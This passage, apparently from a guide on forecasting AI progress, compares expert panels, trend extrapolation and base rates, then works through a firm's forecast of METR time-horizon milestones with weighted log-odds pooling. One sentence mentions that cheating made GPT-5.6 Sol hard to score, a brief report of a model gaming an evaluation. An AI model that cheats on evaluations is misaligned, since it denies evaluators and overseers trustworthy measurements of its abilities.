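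These four results are some evidence that AI experts forecast AI better, but they are far from proof. If the results were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two columns, and the experts' forecasts would have made the combined outcome about 65 times as likely as the forecasts in the other column did. But the same surge in language models lay behind all four. With a correlation of 0.7, as in the earlier example, they count as about 1.3 independent questions, and a rough correction (65 to the power of 1.3/4) lowers the ratio to about 4.

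The climate questions give another reason for caution, because there both groups expected too much.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

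The superforecasters expected 32 times as much carbon capture as there was, and the experts 60 times. The experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were therefore closer than the superforecasters' on AI, where progress was fast, and further off on climate technology, where it was slow. The experts in each field may have been more hopeful about the technology they worked on. If so, their AI forecasts were better partly because AI happened to progress quickly.

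The success of the simple rules can't be carried over to AI. The institute's summary doesn't break their accuracy down by subject, and a rule can win overall while failing on AI. Suppose the no-change rule scored 0.3 standard deviations better than a typical participant on 34 questions and a full standard deviation worse on the four AI benchmarks. Its average would be

(34 × 0.3 − 4 × 1)/38 = 0.16

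standard deviations better, even though it would be the wrong rule to use for AI.

The trend rule might not have done well on AI either. The best MATH score rose from 6.9% in August 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022, as the tournament was starting. Extending a straight line in log-odds through those two scores gives a forecast of about 95% for June 2023. The actual score was 69.6%, so a no-change forecast of 50.3% would have been closer. For a later date, after more progress, the trend forecast could have been closer.

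### Panels against trends in energy costs

Researchers have compared expert panels with trends more directly in energy, where cost records go back further than AI benchmarks. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked earlier forecasts of the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. Some forecasts came from structured elicitations of experts, and the others came from four statistical models run on data available in various past years. The models assumed that costs fall at a steady rate over time, or by a steady share each time total installed capacity doubles.

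The models did better than the experts. Their medians were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, and their ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the actual cost much more often. In the forecasts Meng and colleagues collected for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models', so part of the experts' problem was overconfidence. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes reviews of past forecasts in which actual costs and performance also fell outside the experts' ranges too often.

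Both methods underestimated how fast costs would fall, though, with median forecasts that were too high in five of the six cases. Meng and colleagues attribute this mainly to changes across the energy sector, driven by policy, social and market forces, which neither the experts nor the past data captured. The faster progress in AI since 2024 may be a similar case.

In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, the researchers warn against concluding that models usually beat experts. They could compare only six technologies, over ten years at most, and the costs of those technologies tend to move together.

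Choosing a model also requires judgement. *The structure of technological learning* examines the cost of electrolysers, the machines that make hydrogen from water and electricity. It finds that several defensible models give materially different projections even when they assume the same learning rate. One choice is whether to assume that experience with one type of electrolyser, or in one country, also lowers costs elsewhere. An AI forecaster faces a similar choice in deciding whether to treat progress on programming tasks as evidence about accounting.

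Farmer and Lafond's test showed that trend methods have a longer record when the data are good. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* relies on such methods because most larger models of energy and the economy have overestimated the cost of renewables. Sarma and colleagues say extrapolation also worked reasonably well for Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

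When a technology is too new to have a cost trend, experts can describe its characteristics instead of estimating its price. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a component's design was and how much customising it needed. They then looked up how fast costs had fallen for other technologies with similar ratings. When they tested the method on solar and wind power, its cost ranges overlapped with actual costs 83% to 100% of the time. Experts had done poorly when asked directly for the costs of new technologies. This supports the earlier advice to ask practitioners what makes their work hard and to get the date elsewhere, although nobody has shown that this approach works for AI.

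### Older forecasts, sorted by method

Two larger studies sorted hundreds of published forecasts by method. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine features of a forecast and found that only two had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-horizon forecasts were more accurate than long-horizon ones. But more forecasts by experts eventually came true, so Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

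That division of labour is useful, but the evidence for its first half, that experts are better at judging what is possible, is weaker. The forecasters chose their own events, so the experts may instead have done better by picking safer predictions, such as that computers will get faster. The study can't fully separate these explanations because it didn't apply the methods to the same events.

In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins, one of the same researchers, repeated the exercise for forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. She took 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents, including a 1964 RAND study and the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth*, and could verify 435. After removing 12 outliers, she found that forecasts from trend analysis were more accurate than those from expert opinion, and that every method did better than uninformed guessing. Economic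 forecasts were the least accurate.

Unlike the earlier study, hers found no difference between horizons, perhaps partly because of how she scored forecasts. She counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the predicted time, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine. A two-year forecast about AI could miss by only about seven months. She also excluded more than 40% of the usable forecasts because she couldn't verify them in time or with enough confidence, and vague forecasts were probably more likely to be excluded.

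In both studies, forecasters put dates too early about as often as too late. Together with the misses on hydrogen and solar power, this is evidence against a general rule that experts underestimate technology. The errors are mostly in one direction within a particular field and period, as with AI since 2022.

Computing has been easier to forecast than most fields. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but their data didn't explain why. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future*, Albright (2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. Judges rated fewer than half of the 100 predictions as good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communication. Steady improvement in chips may have helped. AI's recent progress has been less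 steady, so expecting the same accuracy would be risky.

### The four sources side by side

A search found no study that scores practitioners, base rates, trends and panels on the same AI capability questions. The tournament comes closest, but it ended before ChatGPT came out, so it had no group of practitioners with AI experience from their own work. Its no-change rule is the simplest kind of baseline, so we can learn little from it about base rates drawn from carefully chosen reference classes.

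A firm could run a small version of this comparison itself. For each of several dozen tasks that the current model fails, it could ask the practitioner who does the work to estimate the probability that the next model will succeed. On the same day, someone else would make one forecast from the base rate for earlier failures and another from the trend across earlier models, and a panel would give its median forecast. The firm would then run the new model and score all four forecasts. By the formula above, it would need about 71 independent tasks to detect a difference of 0.05 between two methods, so it would have to combine results from several kinds of work and several models.

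No one has yet compared the methods on the same questions, so the rows in the table below rely on different ones. The last column rates the evidence for each source, not the source itself.

| Source | What it needs | Where researchers have tested it | Typical error | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioner's own experience | Fast feedback on the person's own tasks, and a written log | METR's developer trial, on time saved | Expected 24% less time with AI when tasks took 19% more | Fair on misjudged time savings, almost none on forecasts of capability |
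| Base rates | A defensible reference class and an honest count | Transport costs; the no-change rule in the 2022 tournament | Too low when progress speeds up | Good for rare or slow events, weak for AI |
| Trend extrapolation | A consistent series, and a window chosen in advance | Costs of more than 50 technologies; the 2022 tournament; a few AI benchmarks over about a year | Grows quickly with the horizon; misses changes of pace | Good for technology costs, limited for AI |
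| Structured panels | Varied members, a fixed procedure and clear questions | The 2022 tournament; energy costs; AI surveys, including AI Digest's for 2025 | Ranges too narrow; too low on many AI benchmarks, too high on hydrogen and carbon capture | Good that medians beat individuals, fair for AI up to three years ahead, almost none beyond |

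## Combining the sources into one forecast and revising it

No method has proved best on a shared set of questions, so a forecaster can use several and state how much weight each one gets. For example, at the end of August 2026, a software firm whose staff have used coding agents for a year might ask whether METR will report, by December 31, 2027, a model with an 80% time horizon of at least 8 hours. The measurements below are real, but the firm's probabilities are illustrative.

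### Checking whether it has already happened

This check takes a few minutes and is easy to skip. In August 2026, the newest measurement on METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* was still the one from May 8, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the model's 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes and Naam puts it at 4 hours, but the question was still open under either figure.

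The list isn't a complete record of the best models, though. METR warns that it may skip releases, and in August the list had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A model could have passed the 8-hour mark without METR measuring it.

Kinniment and colleagues published new measurements on November 20, so anyone asking after that date needs to check again. Faisal says recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, which presumably refers to the 50% horizon. If the Mythos preview had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours, its 80% horizon was about a fifth as long. At the same ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 8 hours.

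The benchmark-based estimates that Naam compared with real work at OpenAI and Google are also close to the threshold, at roughly 9 hours and 6 hours. But they are converted from Epoch's capability index, and the question is about what METR reports. Only METR's own 80% figure can answer it, so the firm should look that up before doing any arithmetic.

### The trend

Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes log₂(8/3.1) ≈ 1.37 doublings. Counting from May 8, 2026, the horizon would reach 8 hours around the end of October 2026 if it doubles every 4.2 months, or in mid-February 2027 if it doubles every 207 days. It would miss the deadline only if doublings took about 14.5 months or longer, which is less than half as fast as the long-run trend.

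Fithian's results give some support for using a straight line here. The flat stretch he found ends at about 30 minutes of human time, and from 3 to 8 hours difficulty rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time.

The exact starting point matters little with so much time left. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would put the May reading between 4.0 and 4.6 hours. That would bring the projected date forward by at most about two months if horizons double every 4.2 months, and by less than four months at the slower rate.

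The firm still shouldn't be 99% sure, because the record is short and trends change. At the long-run rate, the horizon would double 2.9 times by the end of 2027, about 1.5 more doublings than it takes to reach 8 hours. If the standard error of that projection is also 1.5 doublings, and errors follow a bell curve, the chance of reaching that length in time is about 85%, which the firm uses as its trend input.

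### Why the panel expects a later date

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a very different answer. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028.

Part of the gap comes from timing. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the Mythos reading appeared three days before the survey closed. Someone who started from 1.5 hours and used the 207-day doubling time would have expected 8 hours in September 2027 instead of February. An old starting point therefore explains a delay of about half a year, not several years.

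The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Their median forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 implies that the horizon doubles about every 216 days, and at that rate it would reach 8 hours in September 2027. Their median forecast for reaching 8 hours is mid-2030, which would require each doubling after 2026 to take almost three years. Some experts may expect such a slowdown. But the two medians can come from different people, and people who answer the questions separately may not notice that their answers conflict.

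Wording could explain some of the rest. The institute describes the event as 80% success on tasks that take a person "8 hours or more". A panelist might take that to include tasks of 20 or 40 hours, and 80% success on those would be much harder to reach than a horizon of exactly 8 hours.

The published medians don't include a probability for the end of 2027, so the firm has to guess one. It must be below 50% for both groups if "by 2028" means by the end of that year. The firm picks 0.45 for superforecasters and 0.25 for experts, and uses 0.35 for the panel. The firm would do better to show a few forecasters the May reading and ask them its exact question.

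### What the staff are forecasting

The firm's engineers put the probability at 0.30. They have spent a year watching agents fail on jobs that take a day, and they doubt this will change by the end of 2027.

Professionals may be right about their own jobs but still wrong about METR's tasks. An 8-hour task in METR's set is one that a new hire or outside contractor could do in 8 hours, not an engineer who already knows the code. On tasks close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR therefore cautions against reading a horizon as the success rate for each task.

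Success also varies with the type of work. At OpenAI, agents working alone succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run the company's models. An engineer who mainly does work like writing that code will have a lower opinion of agents than a colleague whose work is more like monitoring training runs.

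For these reasons, the firm gives its staff's views little weight on this question. It should also make a separate forecast about its own jobs, because an 8-hour horizon on METR's tasks wouldn't mean that an agent could take over a day of the firm's work. The staff's saved failures and knowledge of the code would count for much more in that forecast.

### From three estimates to one

The firm weights the trend at 0.5, the panel at 0.35 and the staff at 0.15, and averages the log-odds:

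ln(p/(1 − p)) = 0.5 × ln(0.85/0.15) + 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.65) + 0.15 × ln(0.30/0.70)

The three terms, 0.867, −0.217 and −0.127, add up to 0.524, which corresponds to a probability of 0.63. An ordinary weighted average would give 0.59. The choice of method matters more when one input is extreme. If the firm raised the trend input to 0.95, the log-odds method would give 0.76 and the ordinary average 0.64.

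The estimate so far is only the probability that a model reaches the horizon. The question also requires METR to publish a reading that the firm can compare with the earlier ones. METR added models to its list on 15 dates between March 2025 and May 2026, and given that base rate, it would be surprising if it published nothing more before 2028.

A comparable reading is less certain. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using in August, and the best models had already outgrown many of them. When METR last changed its tasks, it retested fewer than half of the older models, and cheating later made GPT-5.6 Sol hard to score. The firm puts the chance of a comparable reading at 0.7, which gives

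0.63 × 0.7 = 0.44

for the question as worded. The 0.7 has to be the chance of a comparable reading if a model has reached 8 hours. That is lower than the chance of a reading for some model or other, because the strongest models are the hardest to measure. The multiplication also assumes that the answer is no if METR publishes nothing suitable. If the firm had agreed to cancel the question in that case, 0.63 would be closer to the right forecast.

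The firm risks subtracting the same doubt twice. Some panelists may already have lowered their forecasts because they thought METR would run out of suitable tasks. The firm should ask panelists to assume that a good measurement will exist, then apply its own 0.7.

### How much the weights matter

The weights are a judgement, so the firm should try others.

| Weights (trend, panel, staff) | Chance that a model reaches 8 hours | Question as worded |
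|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 0.5, 0.35, 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| One third each | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.32 |

With the original weights, lowering the chance of a comparable reading from 0.7 to 0.5 reduces the forecast to 0.31, and raising it to 0.9 increases the forecast to 0.57. This range is wider than the one in the last column of the table, so an hour spent studying METR's publication habits would probably improve the forecast more than an afternoon spent debating how far to trust experts.

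The firm also doesn't need to worry about small differences in probability. If the true probability is 0.44 and the firm says 0.37, its expected Brier score is worse by 0.07², or about 0.005.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The panelists have seen METR's chart, and many of the firm's engineers probably have too, so their estimates already include some of the trend. If the panel's 0.35 came from giving the trend a weight of 40% and the panelists' other reasons 60%, those other reasons alone would imply a probability of 0.10. The trend's total weight in the firm's forecast would then be 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.4, or 0.64, instead of 0.5.

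Averaging limits this problem because the weights add up to 1, so the result always falls between the lowest and highest inputs. Multiplying the odds, as if each source were new evidence, would be much worse. If two forecasters both say 0.8 after reading the same METR post, each gives odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying these gives 16 to 1, or 0.94, although the second forecaster added no new evidence.

The firm can reduce the overlap by showing all panelists the trend and asking how far they would move from it, and why. An answer like "I'd go lower because METR's next tasks will be harder" adds information that isn't in the chart. "I'd stay close to the trend" is also a reasonable answer, but the firm shouldn't count it as additional evidence for the trend.

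The public alarm of November 2026 shows how sources can overlap. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who now expects an intelligence explosion (a very rapid rise in ability as AI systems improve AI) in 2027. It also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who says some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The magazine calls METR's report on Anthropic the most influential new evidence behind the mood. If several people are alarmed by that report, which is partly redacted, the firm still has only one piece of evidence.

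The report could still justify a modest change. If the firm assumed that all models had sped up as much as Anthropic's and raised its trend input from 0.85 to 0.95, its forecast for the question as worded would rise from 0.44 to 0.53. A smaller increase seems more sensible, because the finding concerns only one company.

### When to use equal weights

The firm has no record of how well its sources predict time horizons, so it can't calculate weights from past accuracy. Weights estimated from three or four settled questions would mostly reflect luck. Equal weights avoid this problem, and they stop the person running the exercise from choosing weights that produce the answer she expected.

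But with equal weights, the forecast depends on how the firm counts its sources. If it collected estimates from engineers and managers separately and both groups said 0.30, there would be four sources instead of three, and the staff would get half the total weight. The chance of reaching 8 hours would fall from 0.52 to 0.46 without any new information. Equal weights also keep the firm from giving a source less weight when it has good reason to, for example because the engineers are mostly thinking about their own code.

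A fair compromise is to start with equal weights for groups defined in advance and adjust them only partway towards the weights that seem right. With weights halfway between equal and the firm's original ones, the chance of reaching 8 hours is 0.58 and the forecast for the question as worded is 0.40. The firm could report "about 40%, and between 30% and 55% under other reasonable assumptions".

### Deciding in advance what would change the forecast

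The firm will need to revise its forecast for the end of 2027 as news arrives. It should decide beforehand which events will change the forecast and by how much, because almost any news can seem to confirm what people already think. It could have prepared the following table of hypothetical readings in August for METR's next comparable reading, using November 20 as the date.

| Next 80% reading | Trend input | Chance that a model reaches 8 hours by the end of 2027 |
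|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 5 hours | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6.5 hours | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 8 hours or more | not needed | The answer is yes |

The trend inputs are again based on a doubling every 207 days. The standard error falls from 1.5 to 1.2 doublings because less time remains. The other two inputs and the weights stay the same.

If the longest horizon were still 3.1 hours, the forecast would fall only from 0.63 to about 0.51, and a reading just under 8 hours would raise it to about 0.75. A 5-hour reading would mean progress had been slower than the long-run trend since May, but it would leave the forecast almost unchanged because less growth would be needed and less time would remain for surprises. The measurements alone would not justify halving the forecast after one disappointing reading.

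The firm also needs rules for revising the chance of a comparable reading. After a new comparable measurement, the firm could raise that chance from 0.7 to 0.8, because METR would have shown that it can still measure the best models. If nothing comparable has appeared by June 2027, the firm could lower the chance to 0.5.

METR's November update is a difficult case for such rules. Faisal reports that the new task set includes much longer tasks and that most of the human completion times are estimates. The firm should decide whether a reading from the new set counts before looking at the 80% figure. It could reasonably accept the reading if METR also gives new results for several older models, which would show how much the change of tasks moved the numbers.

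In the first week after a new model's release, staff try it on whatever comes to mind, talk with excited or annoyed colleagues, and form an opinion from a handful of attempts. The firm can let them record these impressions but have them change their estimate only after they have rerun the saved tasks.

### Scoring every quarter

The main question won't be resolved until the end of 2027 unless a model passes 8 hours sooner, so the firm needs smaller questions to get feedback before then. Each quarter it could ask whether METR will add a model to its list, whether the longest 80% horizon will pass a stated value, and how many of 40 saved failures the next agent will fix. For each question, the firm records forecasts from the staff, the panel and the trend, then scores each one and the combined forecast.

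The weights should then follow the record, but slowly. The firm could treat its starting weights as if they were worth 70 settled questions, roughly the number it takes to detect a modest difference between two methods. Suppose that after a year it has 12 settled questions and Brier scores of 0.12 for the trend, 0.18 for the panel and 0.24 for the staff. Weights in proportion to the inverse of those scores would be 46%, 31% and 23%. Starting from equal weights, the new weight for the trend is

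(70 × 0.333 + 12 × 0.46)/82 = 0.35

and the panel and staff get 0.33 and 0.32. A year of good results has barely changed anything. That may disappoint whoever ran the trend forecast, but 12 questions about the same few models can't justify much more.

The firm can also use the log to find mistakes in how it forecasts. A common one is changing the reference class after seeing the result. For example, someone may respond to a low reading by proposing to measure the trend only from publicly released models. The proposal may be sensible, but the firm should apply it only from the next question onwards and keep scoring the old version alongside it.

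Ranges that never get wider are another warning sign. A new set of tasks or a big miss should make the firm less certain, at least for a while. If the firm's 80% ranges are well calibrated, three or more of the first five independent results will fall outside them only about 6% of the time. If that many do, the firm should assume its ranges are too narrow.

Staff estimates can also rise after every impressive launch and fall again a few weeks later. The firm can check for this by comparing the dates of its estimates with release dates. If it finds the pattern, it should collect estimates on fixed dates and average the last two or three. Otherwise its forecast will depend on whether the quarter ended just after a launch.

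### Asking an AI system

The firm could also ask an AI system for a forecast. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. It cites ForecastBench, where AI systems were reported in July 2026 to have matched superforecasters, and the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest that an AI system won in September. The best systems are usually specialised ones from startups such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen, with general models like ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. Hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, so this is a big change for a firm that couldn't have afforded one.

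Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest, has objected to the claim of parity. Caution is still reasonable, because ForecastBench's adjustment for difficulty could produce a small lead for either side.

The more important question for this firm is whether forecasters who are accurate on elections or economic data are also accurate on AI progress. Astral Codex Ten says that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI every year. In the summer of 2026, shortly before OpenAI's still unconfirmed claim of a Navier–Stokes proof, these forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Even if the proof holds up, this one case wouldn't show much, because events with a 5% chance sometimes happen.

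The forecasting specialists the blog's author spoke to disagree about what the misses since 2022 show. Some think the misses amount to one large correlated error, which needn't continue. Others suspect that the usual winning strategy, starting from a base rate and making small adjustments, works worse for AI than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws, the regular relationship between computing power and model performance. If the second group is right, an AI forecaster that has learned the usual strategy will make the same kind of error.

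Changing the prompt doesn't seem to help. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told the author that asking an AI forecaster to adopt the views of people who expect very fast progress just makes it raise its estimates on every AI question, without working out what those views imply.

AI systems are also weak at conditional questions. This firm might ask, for example, "If METR replaces its tasks again, will it retest the older models?" In a test about a year before the blog post, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. The specialists expected the systems to improve gradually and thought they were still worse than top superforecasters, but didn't want to guess how the systems compared with an average smart person. The institute is working on a better test.

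A good conditional forecast still wouldn't show cause and effect. If a firm asks an AI forecaster whether companies that adopt agents early will grow faster, the correct answer could be yes simply because companies that were already growing can afford to adopt early. One proposed solution is to have the AI forecast many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but manageable for a machine. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study the problem, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

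The firm can get the most from an AI forecaster by giving it the parts of the problem that resemble ordinary questions. For example, the firm could ask it whether METR will add a model to its list by March, which depends on the organisation's habits and can be forecast from a record of past dates. The evidence for AI forecasters is weakest on questions about AI progress, such as when the 80% horizon will reach 8 hours.

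An AI forecaster's estimate probably also reflects METR's posts, the panel's results and much of the commentary on both, so it overlaps with the firm's other sources. Three AI systems that agree may be drawing on the same few web pages. The firm can score an AI forecaster every quarter from the start, but give it zero weight in the combined forecast until it has a record. Only questions about the future should count towards that record, because the answers to older questions may already be available to the system.
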